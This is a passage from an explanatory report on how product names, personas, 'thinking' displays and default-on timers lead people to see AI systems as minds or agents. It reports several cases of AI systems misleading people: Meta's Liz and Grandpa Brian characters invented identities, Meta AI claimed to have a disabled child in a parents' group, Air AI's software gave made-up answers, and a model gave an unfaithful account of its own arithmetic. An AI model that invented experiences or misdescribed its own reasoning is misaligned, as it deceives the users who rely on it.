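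Using Theta also seems to have weakened the impression that some of the videos left. In the companion group, people who answered the questions before doing the ratings gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities (5.41) than people who did the ratings first (5.83). The tool group showed a similar drop. However, Theta contradicted itself half the time, and a customer's first week with a good commercial product would probably leave a better impression.

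A five-minute video is an imperfect stand-in for branding. Participants were paid to watch an explicit argument, presented like a lesson. A brand name is a word or two from a company with something to sell, and people may see it every day for years alongside software whose behaviour they can observe. Repetition could strengthen the name's effect, or experience could weaken it, but Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of a single message. They also tested reliance with trivia questions that had nothing at stake. Participants never had to decide whether Theta should send an email or spend money, the kind of decision in which a mistaken belief about an agent would do the most damage.

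### One name for several products

Microsoft's use of the name Copilot shows how a brand can mislead people without suggesting that the product has a mind. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, examined claims on Microsoft's website as part of its routine monitoring. Its decision, *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), is dated 30 May, and its parent organisation, BBB National Programs, announced the findings on 9 June in *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025).

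Microsoft used the name Copilot for AI features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and also for Business Chat, a chatbot that could draw on a company's internal data. Copilot in Word could create a document and Copilot in PowerPoint could create slides, but Business Chat could only produce text. It could draft the contents of a presentation, but the user had to copy the text into PowerPoint. In terms of the four questions, a request for a summary might have the same trigger, the same goal and much the same steps in Business Chat as in one of the apps, but the software differed in what it could change.

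Microsoft's website also said that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data" and that Business Chat helped people "in the flow of work". The National Advertising Division thought these phrases suggested that Copilot worked continuously across the applications, with fewer manual steps. Because of this wording and the use of the Copilot name for every product, it concluded that consumers "would not necessarily understand the differences" between Business Chat and the other Copilot products. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any material limits on how Business Chat helps users. It did not ask Microsoft to drop the shared name, and Business Chat has since become Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

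The division had no survey of how people understood the advertising, so it used its own expertise, as it does in such cases, to judge what a reasonable customer would take from it. Microsoft submitted customer feedback that showed no confusion between Business Chat and the other features, but the division called this feedback limited. A lack of complaints is weak evidence anyway, since a customer who pastes text into PowerPoint may assume that this is how the product works.

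Microsoft also argued that its main audience was technology and business decision-makers, who could question their account manager during a sales process that lasts about nine months. The division replied that this process cannot make up for a misleading advertisement that brought the customer in. In its closing statement, Microsoft said it disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and what that phrasing implied, but would follow the recommendations.

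The division did find reasonable support for the claims that Copilot can summarise documents and draft text. The advertising did not mention Copilot's limits on file length, including 3,000 words for rewriting, but Microsoft's records showed that very few users reached them, and the division accepted that they made no difference in practice. It was more doubtful about a claim that up to 75 per cent of users "say they are more productive". The figure came from a survey of 885 users about their own impressions, and the division noted that their existing views of AI and Copilot might have biased their answers. The experiment on the "AI-assisted" label gives some support to this concern, though the label affected expectations but not ratings after use.

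Someone who overestimated Business Chat lost a little time copying and pasting, but underestimating a product could do more harm. A person who has spent two years with a chatbot that only produces text may not notice that a new feature under the same name can send messages or move files. The ChatGPT brand now covers both kinds of product, so people could plausibly make this mistake, although the Copilot decision provides no evidence of how often they do.

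### Selling ordinary automation as agents

Gartner calls it "agent washing" when a company rebrands an existing product as an agent although the product has no substantial ability to act as one. The original product may be a chatbot, an AI assistant or *robotic process automation*, software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps, such as copying figures from one form to another. In June 2025 Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were "real".

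Gartner sells advice on buying technology, and it did not explain in its announcement how it counted the vendors or distinguished genuine agents from relabelled products. The estimate is also about eighteen months old, and models and products have changed a great deal since then. It is reasonable evidence that relabelling was common in 2025 but a poor guide to the proportion of genuine agents on sale now.

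The practice has not disappeared. In May 2026, Gartner (2026) warned of it in the market for supply chain planning software, which helps companies decide what to make, store and ship. Gartner analyst Jan Snoeckx said that most of the agentic features on offer interpreted questions, made recommendations or supported conversation, without fundamentally changing how anyone made decisions. By Gartner's definition, truly autonomous planning would mean generating plans, selecting the best one and carrying it out without human intervention. This test is stricter than the ordinary definition of an agent, since many engineers would use the term for a product that works out a plan and then waits for approval.

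Customers' disappointment is harder to interpret. Gartner (2025) surveyed marketing-technology leaders and found that 45 per cent of those already testing or using vendors' AI agents said the agents fell short of the promised business performance. But half of all the leaders surveyed said their own organisations lacked the technical and data systems that agents need. Some of the products may have been relabelled automation, and others may have been real agents that the customers' systems couldn't support.

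The case of Air AI is much clearer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in August 2025. According to the complaint, FTC (2025), Air AI sold a package of coaching and software for $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to resell its software for up to $100,000. The main attraction was a program for telephone sales, sometimes called Odin. Air AI claimed that it could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and do the whole job of "a full time agent", meaning a human one. In one marketing video, the company compared the software with an average sales representative and claimed that it needed "zero management", never burned out and "always has great energy/attitude".

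According to the complaint, however, some customers never got access to the program. Those who did had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask, and the program often failed at basic tasks such as placing calls or taking down an email address. The complaint says one customer spent months building a test agent to answer questions about a builder's floor plans. The software read out parts of the script not meant for callers, hung up on people just after they answered, and gave made-up answers to questions the script didn't cover.

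If the complaint is accurate, Air AI's product seemed autonomous largely because of its advertising. The company described it as a tireless colleague that managed itself, while customers supplied its answers line by line. The only unscripted answers were those it made up, which were faults. These are allegations, which Air AI settled before any trial. The proposed settlement announced by the FTC bans the company and its operators from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, of which they owe only $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount. Besides the claims about AI, the charges covered promised earnings and refunds that customers did not receive.

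The Air AI case is one of a series about "AI washing", the wider practice of exaggerating what a product's AI can do. The law firm DLA Piper counted thirteen such FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026 in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the total evidently depends on what one includes. Both note that the cases increasingly involve claims made to other businesses, and DLA Piper found such claims in seven of the last eight. In the thirteenth, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The FTC (2026) finalized the settlement orders in August.

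Since 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has brought cases against investment advisers who misrepresented their use of AI. Fleischaker also lists faults that the National Advertising Division keeps finding in AI advertising, such as selling features that don't exist yet and demonstrating better results than the product can reliably deliver.

Regulators in these cases ask whether the product did what the seller claimed. They have said less about whether advertising leads people to see intentions in software, although Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has criticised humanlike language about agents as an attempt to avoid liability. A company could call its chatbot a companion, deliver exactly what it described, and still lead people to attribute more of a mind to it, the effect that Chen and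 colleagues observed. Regulators can also miss products whose names understate what they can do. Copilot and Air AI both did less than the advertising suggested, which gave disappointed buyers an obvious reason to complain, but a buyer whose "assistant" has wider permissions than the name suggests may have no complaint until the software uses them.

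## Personas, first-person speech and displays of thinking

People using a product encounter its *persona*, the name, voice, picture, character and manner of speech that a company gives it. As with the fuzzy characters of OpenAI's dots, a persona need not change the answer to any of the four questions, but each part of it can suggest something about what the software is doing.

| Part of the persona | What the software is doing | What a user may infer |
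|---|---|---|
| Name and picture | Displaying a label and an image that somebody chose | The same individual is there every time |
| Voice | Turning text into sound | Someone is speaking, and has a mood |
| The word "I" | Generating the pronoun that fits the sentence | There is a self that did or decided something |
| Claims of feeling or experience | Generating text that suits the conversation or the company's instructions | It has emotions, or a life outside the chat |
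| Memory of past talks | Adding stored notes or old messages to the text the model works from | It has been thinking about the user in the meantime |
| Text that appears bit by bit | Showing text as the model generates it, or releasing it at a set pace | Someone is typing |
| "Thinking" and similar status lines | Showing that a request is in progress, sometimes with text generated before the answer | It is deliberating and taking care |

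Some of these inferences are closer to the truth than others. A chatbot with stored notes does retain information about its user, so a user who concludes that it "remembers" them is roughly right. They would be wrong to imagine that it wonders about them between chats.

A chatbot's claims about its memory and feelings can change how people respond to it. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them. In another, a mental health chatbot seemed more empathetic when it displayed short reflections such as "That makes me sad" before replying. People disagree about whether a language model could feel sad, but claims of ordinary experience are easier to assess. If a chatbot describes its childhood, for example, the description is false.

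### How a company gives a model its character

Nobody writes a chatbot's replies in advance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn from large amounts of data, developing their own strategies for solving problems, and that developers cannot easily read those strategies. Much of that data is people writing about themselves, so a model learns how sentences that begin with "I" tend to continue. Companies then train it further to give the kinds of reply they want. The operator can also add a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user doesn't normally see.

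A system prompt can change a chatbot's character in minutes. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, into four chatbots. Some versions had a human emoji and the name Alex (or a local equivalent), wrote informally and varied the speed and length of their replies, while others had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. Separate instructions made the chatbot either warm, with social follow-up questions, or strictly factual. A user who felt that Alex was taking an interest would have noticed a real feature of the text, but it was there because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to ask those questions.

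### Why a chatbot can't reliably explain itself

A chatbot generates explanations of its own behavior in the same way as the rest of its text, and they can be plausible without being true. Researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside their model Claude as it added 36 and 59, and found one process estimating the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, its response instead described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

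*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Asking for an explanation may also influence the decision the model is supposed to explain. A model may also produce a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to agree with the user or make things up.

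The explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that for every model tested, reading its explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own verdict on it, such as whether its tone was positive. Larger models were much more likely to find an edit that worked. The researchers concluded that such explanations can be useful evidence but need testing.

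Researchers can test an explanation by running the model again on similar cases. A user who asks a chatbot why it sent a message last night has one case and no easy way to test the answer. The cause may also lie outside the model, in something its input doesn't mention, as with ChatGPT's question about high school.

### Meta's invented people

In January 2025, journalists questioned several AI characters that Meta had placed on its social networks, as Ma (2025) reports in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*. The characters had attracted attention after a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company planned AI products with bios, profile pictures and the ability to generate content. One account, "Liz", presented itself as a "Black queer momma", and another, "Grandpa Brian", as a retired African American entrepreneur born in Harlem in 1938.

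Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liz about its creators. The account listed ten white men, a white woman and an Asian man, and called the lack of black creators a "glaring omission". When she pressed it, the account agreed that its existence "perpetuates harm" and asked whether a "redemption arc" seemed possible. The account had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American. When Attiah asked about this, it replied that it had started with a "false backstory" and that talking to her had made it claim its "actual identity".

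Grandpa Brian's story changed too. Its replies to CNN's Allison Morrow first said that its identity drew on a real man named Brian and 99 other people, then that its biography was entirely fictional. When Morrow asked whether its goal was to make money for Meta, it answered yes, then compared its grandfatherly love to the tactics of cult leaders.

The journalists started these exchanges and asked pointed questions, and the model generated answers that fitted them. The accounts did not change sides, as the headline on Ma's article implies by saying that they "turn on" Meta. There is no sign that the model had a list of the staff who built Liz or a copy of Meta's business plan, and Meta did not respond when CNN asked whether Brian's story was credible. Some of the accusations may still be true. It would not be surprising if Meta wanted its characters to increase engagement, but Brian's confession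 is not evidence that it did. Liz also had no "actual identity" to reveal to one person and hide from another.

Meta deleted the accounts amid the backlash. A spokeswoman told CNN that they were part of an early experiment, and that Meta was removing them to fix a bug that prevented people from blocking them. The bug was a real problem, but she did not address the invented biographies, which drew most of the criticism.

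### Voice, pronouns and the look of a conversation

Liz and Brian combined a name, a picture, a life story and a chatty manner, so we can't tell from their case which of these mattered most. Experiments can test such features separately. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults asked a simulated language model set questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers except for the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants also heard the answers in a computer-generated voice.

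People who heard the system's voice rated the system as more humanlike and its answers as more accurate. The voice did not affect their overall trust in the system or how likely they were to check its answers elsewhere. The word "I" made no overall difference to human-likeness or accuracy ratings, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers less accurate. This was a weak test of the pronoun because people could easily skip the stock phrase it appeared in. "I found" also implies much less about the system than "I wanted to check in". Apple's guidelines for Siri recommended avoiding personal pronouns, though most chatbots now use them freely.

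Giving software a voice may also make people less careful. In *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Shi and Xue (2026) argue that talking to an AI removes some of the friction that normally makes people think, and that the fluency of the exchange gives the false impression that careful thought has already happened.

Liu, Ma and Yao (2026) found in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?* that software can seem like a social partner even without a voice. They asked 345 students on an online MBA course to imagine buying noise-cancelling headphones. All the students saw the same products, presented as either a page of search results, an AI-written summary or a simulated chat, and then chose words for the system's role. The researchers used these choices to group the students by whether they saw the system mainly as a tool, as an assistant, or as an adviser and collaborator.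 The adviser group included 17 per cent of those who saw the search results and 31 per cent of those who saw the chat.

The students only looked at static pages, so a few lines laid out as a dialogue were apparently enough to change how some of them saw the system. Yet they found the AI summary just as conversational as the chat, and only 22 per cent of those who saw the summary were in the adviser group. Someone who sees a chatbot as an adviser may credit it with judgement without expecting it to buy the headphones, since an adviser leaves the decision to the client.

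### Things that move at human speed

Speed is a less obvious part of a persona. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007, *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*) found in four studies that people see more mind in things that move at about human speed. In the first study, the animals whose speed people judged closest to that of humans also seemed to have the most mind. In the second, 63 students watched films of robots, action figures and simple animations at different speeds, and rated them most conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent at a human pace. The researchers suggested that the fastest figures may have looked automated.

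One of the studies used films of a purple blob moving down a city street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved at the same speed in every version, but the researchers sped up or slowed down the people in the background. The 94 viewers attributed the most mind to the blob when it moved at the same speed as the people, although the effect was small. Morewedge and colleagues proposed that people evolved to infer what others are thinking where doing so is useful. It helps them predict a creature that moves at their own speed, but is little use with a rock or something too fast to catch or avoid.

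A later study casts doubt on this interpretation. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, showed people videos of pedestrians. Viewers credited those who walked at an average speed with more good mental traits but fewer bad ones. If a normal pace simply made viewers see more mind in a pedestrian, both kinds of trait should have increased. Viewers may just have a better opinion of people who walk normally.

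Neither paper studied text. Many chatbots display their replies as they generate them, which looks a little like typing but is usually much faster than anyone can type. Pauses may matter more than the speed of the text. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which users of text chatbots preferred a short delay to a long one or none at all, because it seemed more realistic. A typing indicator also gave novice users a stronger feeling that someone was there, but typing errors made chatbots seem less human.

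Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, tested how people interpret a delayed answer. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each answer began to appear. The program held the answer back until the time was up, regardless of how difficult the question was.

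In one experiment, using a timer to make people wait longer for an AI's answers made the answers seem slightly more thoughtful. People who waited 2 seconds rated their thoughtfulness 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for people who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 2-second group also found the answers less useful than the 9-second group did, but the length of the wait did not affect trust. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while others suspected a poor connection or another technical problem. The most common response, from 63 people, was that it made little or no difference. Outside the experiment, a longer wait sometimes does reflect more processing, because some models work through a problem at greater length before answering.

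### What "Thinking" displays

Some status lines are decorative. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows playful verbs while it processes a request, and Classmethod's *I felt soothed by Claude Code's Spinner Verbs* explains that users can replace them with their own. A verb the user typed in can't describe what the model is doing, although the moving symbol beside it still shows that the program is busy.

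Other products display whole sentences of "thinking". In reasoning models, these may come from text the model generates on its way to an answer, but they can also be written only for display. Cox and colleagues tested the effect of such a display on 234 people, who told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw the chatbot's "thinking" in a pane for five seconds before its advice appeared. GPT-4o wrote this text following a separate instruction to describe the chatbot's values and intentions, with an emphasis on either emotional support or expertise. The instruction for writing the advice was the same for all three groups.

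Compared with no pane, the pane about emotional support raised ratings of the chatbot's empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100 and its warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7. The pane about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100. Neither affected how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to use it again. The group without a pane had no five-second display to watch, so the pause may account for part of the difference. But the words mattered too, because the chatbot seemed more emotionally responsive with the emotional support pane than with the expertise pane, and both lasted equally long.

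One participant wrote that the pause to think "made the conversation feel more real and human". Others found the sympathy fake or patronising, and some felt let down when the advice was less caring than they expected from the thinking. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant with 270 Reddit users in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* and found that adding a brief rationale did not reliably make it seem more intelligent.

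### What people noticed in ten countries

Most of these experiments used American participants and isolated one or two cues. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues let people in ten countries chat freely, in their own language, and asked what had seemed human. In the first of two studies, 1,100 people talked to GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food and cooking, and 68 per cent rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike. On similar scales, 90 per cent rated it as intelligent and 75 per cent as conscious.

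Participants themselves gave quite different explanations when the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The flow of the conversation was mentioned by 32 per cent, its understanding of their perspective by 24 per cent and its response speed by 23 per cent. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, a soul or intentions. These percentages are approximate because another AI model sorted the answers, and even two human raters often disagreed about how to classify them. Still, people who tick "conscious" on a form may not have had consciousness in mind during the chat. The result also suggests that people can find a chatbot very human without attributing much agency to it, at least in a conversation about cooking, where it only talks.

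Human-likeness ratings averaged 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the scores, and most samples had only 100 people, so the study doesn't establish why the countries differed.

The second study tested the four versions of the chatbot on 2,400 people in six countries. Compared with the plainest version, the human design alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.21 points out of 5, the sociable manner alone by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39. Neither change, alone or combined with the other, made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

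To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send any number to the AI. The points they sent were tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike. They wrote more to the most humanlike version, apparently because it wrote more to them.

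These are averages, and some effects differed between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike design increased people's stated trust and their wish to use the chatbot again. In Japan, the version with a humanlike design but no added warmth reduced both. These comparisons were exploratory and covered many outcomes, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### The case for human manners

Designers have a reasonable argument for making software behave like a person. People can use a conversational program with skills they already have, such as asking a question, interrupting and saying "no, the other one". They also seem to want humanlike software. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 80 per cent said they would prefer an AI even more humanlike than the one they had just used. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people's trust in automation rose after they used a chatbot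 whose personality they could adjust, although the chatbot's competence may explain part of the increase.

But people can like a chatbot's manners without finding it easier to use, and few of these studies measured whether people finished a task faster or made fewer mistakes. Tan and colleagues did ask about effort and frustration, and found that making people wait for a more "thoughtful" answer had no significant effect on either.

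Making software more humanlike often fails to change how much people trust it, although critics of humanlike design often assume that it makes people trust software too much. People who see a system as more human do tend to trust it more. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports this pattern for an AI that supports decisions, and *Believing Anthropomorphism* and the second cross-country study found it too. Some people may be more inclined both to trust a machine and to see it as human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the design, the users and the setting. Their research took place at Google, which sells chatbots. The conversations were short, harmless and text-only, so they provide little evidence about a lonely person who talks to a companion every night, or a manager who lets an agent answer the mail.

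In the cross-country study, system prompts prevented the chatbot from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions, and people still found the friendlier versions more humanlike. A company can therefore give its software an informal manner without inventing a childhood for it, as in the case of Grandpa Brian.

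## Features that are on by default and act unasked

In most of the experiments on personas, the chatbot waited for the user to type something. Many products now start by themselves, and the trigger may be a timer on a company's server. The user sees only what the software does, so it is easy to suppose that the software decided to do it.

*Perceived AGI* (2026), a paper on what makes an AI system believable as a mind, hypothesizes that unprompted action is a strong signal of a mind because it is hard to explain without an internal source. It reports no controlled comparison. What users know about the trigger probably matters more than whether they asked for anything at that moment.

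Default settings affect whether users know what triggers a feature. A *default-on* feature is active unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. Someone who sets up a daily summary has to pick a time, so they learn that it runs on a timer. If the summary is on by default, they skip that step and may first learn of the feature when it interrupts them.

### Common triggers

Most unrequested actions have one of four kinds of trigger.

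| Trigger | Example of a rule | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When a workout starts, begin spoken encouragement | A voice in the headphones |
| Timer | Every 30 minutes, check for anything urgent and report it | A message at no obvious moment, and nothing after most of the checks |
| Inactivity | If a question goes unanswered for an hour, post a reply | A comment from an account that nobody addressed |
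| Prediction | If the user probably wants help, offer it | A suggestion that seems to anticipate their next move |

Software plays the largest part in starting an action when it acts on a prediction, because its own estimate determines when it acts. People still set the confidence level it needs before acting. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) cites a classic principle from 1999 that such actions should depend on the software's confidence, the user's goals and the consequences of a mistake.

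Meta has tested letting chatbots that people create in its AI Studio send an inactive user a follow-up message about an earlier conversation. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the guidelines allowed this only if the user had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and the chatbot could try only once. TechCentral.ie reported that one sample persona, "The Maestro of Movie Magic", might ask about the user's favourite new soundtracks. To the user, this would look like a film enthusiast getting back in touch, and if they didn't answer, the chatbot's silence might look tactful. The model would write the message, but Meta's rule would produce both the follow-up and the silence. Project documents quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* list improving "re-engagement and user retention" among Meta's aims.

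### Meta AI in a parents' group

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City parents asked about programmes for children who are "2e", or twice exceptional, meaning both academically gifted and disabled. "Would love to hear your experience good or bad," the parent wrote. According to 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the top-ranked comment came from Meta's assistant, Meta AI. The comment began, "I have a child who is also 2e," then praised the teachers at a particular school and mentioned mixed reviews of another programme.

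Meta had published a rule for replies like this one, which Fast Company Middle East described as "seemingly unprompted". Newsday reported from Facebook's help page that Meta AI would join a group conversation if someone invited it, or if someone asked a question in a post and nobody responded within an hour. Nobody seems to have reported inviting it into the parents' discussion, so an hour without a response is the likelier trigger. The rule also fits a case from the same week, in which a Facebook user near Boston posted about looking for certain items. Exactly one hour later, the assistant offered a "gently used" camera and an air conditioner that it "never ended up using".

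The parent posted the question in the parents' group. If an hour without an answer was the trigger, Facebook's software passed the post to the language model when the hour was up. The model generated a reply, and Facebook published it under the name Meta AI without anyone in the group approving it. Facebook's ranking then put the comment at the top.

The published rule covered only when to reply, and the model itself generated the claim about a child. People in support groups tend to answer questions with sympathy and personal stories. A model trained on such posts will tend to do the same, as Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities and AI ethics, explained in Discover Magazine. In a group where people give things away, the typical reply is an offer of an item, such as a camera. The parent had also asked for people's experiences, which made a personal story even more likely.

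Together, the rule and the model made it look as though someone in the group had noticed a neglected question and decided to help. Neither would have created that impression alone. If a timer had posted "Nobody has replied yet", the message would have looked automatic. If the parent had asked a chatbot the same question, the reply about an invented child would have been just as false, but the parent would have known why it appeared.

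When members of the group confronted the assistant, it produced an apology: "I'm just a large language model, I don't have experiences or children." This was true, but it didn't explain why the assistant had joined in. Neither did Meta's statement that the technology was new and "may not always return the response we intend", which accounts only for a bad answer. Meta had decided that the assistant would reply unasked, and as far as anyone can tell, the rule worked as designed.

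Group administrators could turn the feature off, but the parent who asked the question could not. The parent would get an automatic reply unless a person answered within an hour. In a group of parents, an hour without an answer may just mean that people are at work.

Even an administrator may not know what triggers the software. Symonds (2025), in *Turn off Facebook Group AI*, complained that an assistant called "Damien Fix" had appeared in the group he runs and "randomly" posted wrong answers, which he had to delete. It also tried to start new discussions, which he had to reject, so it needed his approval for a new thread but not for a comment. He reached the settings by adding text to the end of the group's web address. The comments may well have followed a rule, but they would look random to anyone who didn't know it.

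### OpenClaw's timer

The Meta AI rule produced one comment at a time. OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, uses a timer to keep an agent active for weeks. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and published the agents' instructions. Every 20 minutes, a scheduled job sent each agent a one-sentence message telling it to check its "heartbeat" and take part. The agent then read HEARTBEAT.md, a file listing seven steps to follow in order.

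| Step | What the file fixed | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Check notifications | Reply to any comments on its own posts | The wording |
| Read the feed | Fetch the 25 newest posts and find three of interest | Which three |
| Comment | Comment, then solve the site's arithmetic puzzle | What to write |
| Upvote | Upvote everything it finds interesting | What counts as interesting |
| Follow | Follow any agent it has upvoted several times | Very little beyond its earlier upvotes |
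| Post | Consider writing a new post | Whether to write one, and about what |
| Update memory | Save the time of the check | Nothing |

The schedule prompts the agent to visit the forum several times an hour, and its friendships there come largely from the fifth step. Researchers also restarted some sessions by hand after the server or the site's limits had stopped them. A visitor to the forum would see an agent that drops in often, takes an interest in others and gradually makes friends.

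Much of each agent's apparent character came from a separate personality file. OpenClaw's default version includes the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and an instruction to have opinions. When Wilson and colleagues kept the seven steps the same but gave four agents different personality files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent instructed to speak rarely, to 261, for one meant to explain things.

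But the agents also had some real autonomy. Although the timer started the action, no person chose the three posts, wrote the comments, or approved them before they appeared.

People who use OpenClaw as a personal assistant are less likely to see what triggers the model than researchers who write their own schedule. In the version that OpenClaw documented in April 2026, heartbeats, which are scheduled checks by the model, were on by default and usually ran every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. If the model found nothing that needed attention, it replied with a code and the software discarded the reply. A user who had asked to receive the results might therefore get three messages in a day and never notice the other 45 checks. The model did judge that those three matters were worth a message, but a timer set when it checked.

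OpenClaw sent the heartbeat instruction to the model as if the user had typed it, then hid the instruction from the chat history in its own interface. A user who scrolled back to see what had prompted a message would have found only the message. In apps that allowed it, OpenClaw also displayed a typing indicator during the check. One sample checklist in the documentation included the line "If it's daytime, do a lightweight check-in if nothing else is pending". A friendly "Anything you need?" at three in the afternoon could have come from this line, which the user might have copied into the file months before.

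Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar command, which sends a stored instruction to the model as an ordinary user message once an interval has passed and the conversation is idle. Here the user writes the instruction and sets the interval, so they at least have a chance to remember it.

According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, heartbeats have since become ordinary automation jobs, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when they run. Setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which is on by default, normally runs every 30 minutes and sends its results to the owner's direct messages. In April, the checks ran by default without sending anything out. The new default is therefore more likely to produce messages the user didn't ask for, but the user can find the cause more easily because the job appears in a list with its schedule and past runs. If the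 user deletes the job, it doesn't come back.

### Unpredictable gadgets and paid predictions

According to the three-factor theory of Epley and colleagues, people anthropomorphize partly because they want to understand and predict the things around them. Users should therefore be more likely to anthropomorphize a feature when they can't see what triggered it. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested the role of this desire to understand and predict in six studies.

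The researchers first surveyed students. Those whose computers gave them trouble more often were also more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or to behave as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63 others). But people who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and describe them more fancifully, so the researchers then ran experiments.

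In one study, 32 people read about 30 gadgets and rated how far each had traits such as intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Each person read about half the gadgets in a predictable version and half in an unpredictable one. For example, the user could program the predictable version of Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels, either to run away or to jump on top of them. The unpredictable version did one or the other. Unpredictable gadgets scored 2.02 out of 7 on average, and predictable ones 1.69. The researchers had asked participants to take the questions literally. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not simply giving higher scores to gadgets they liked.

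Another 23 people judged similar gadgets while in a brain scanner. They rated the unpredictable gadgets higher for having "a mind of their own" (2.73 against 1.58 on a five-point scale), and a brain region that is often active when people think about other people's minds was also more active. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that participants might mean the phrase as more than a figure of speech. But the same region is involved in other tasks, such as processing rewards, so the scans can't show whether they did.

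In a test of something closer to a chatbot, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum typed ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers were random. Visitors rated Asimo's humanlike mental qualities at 1.87 out of 5 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when eight were yes, and 1.26 when eight were no. The evenly split answers produced reliably higher ratings than the two lopsided sets combined, but the difference from the mostly-yes set alone could have been chance.

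These experiments changed the gadget's behaviour or description. In another, the researchers changed only how much people wanted to predict what a robot would do. They showed 63 people six video clips of the robot, each ending before it had finished what it was doing. Some participants had to guess what came next and were paid a dollar for each correct guess, while the rest just watched. The guessers rated the robot's humanlike qualities at 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for the others. Only the guessers were offered money, so it's unclear whether the guessing or the money made the difference.

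The final study tested whether anthropomorphism helps people feel that they understand something. Its 42 participants watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, and were asked to describe two of these in human terms and two as objectively as they could. They felt slightly better able to understand and predict the ones they had described in human terms, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The study did not test whether their predictions were more accurate. A user who thinks "it likes to check on me in the afternoon" may feel that they understand an assistant without being able to predict when it will next send a message.

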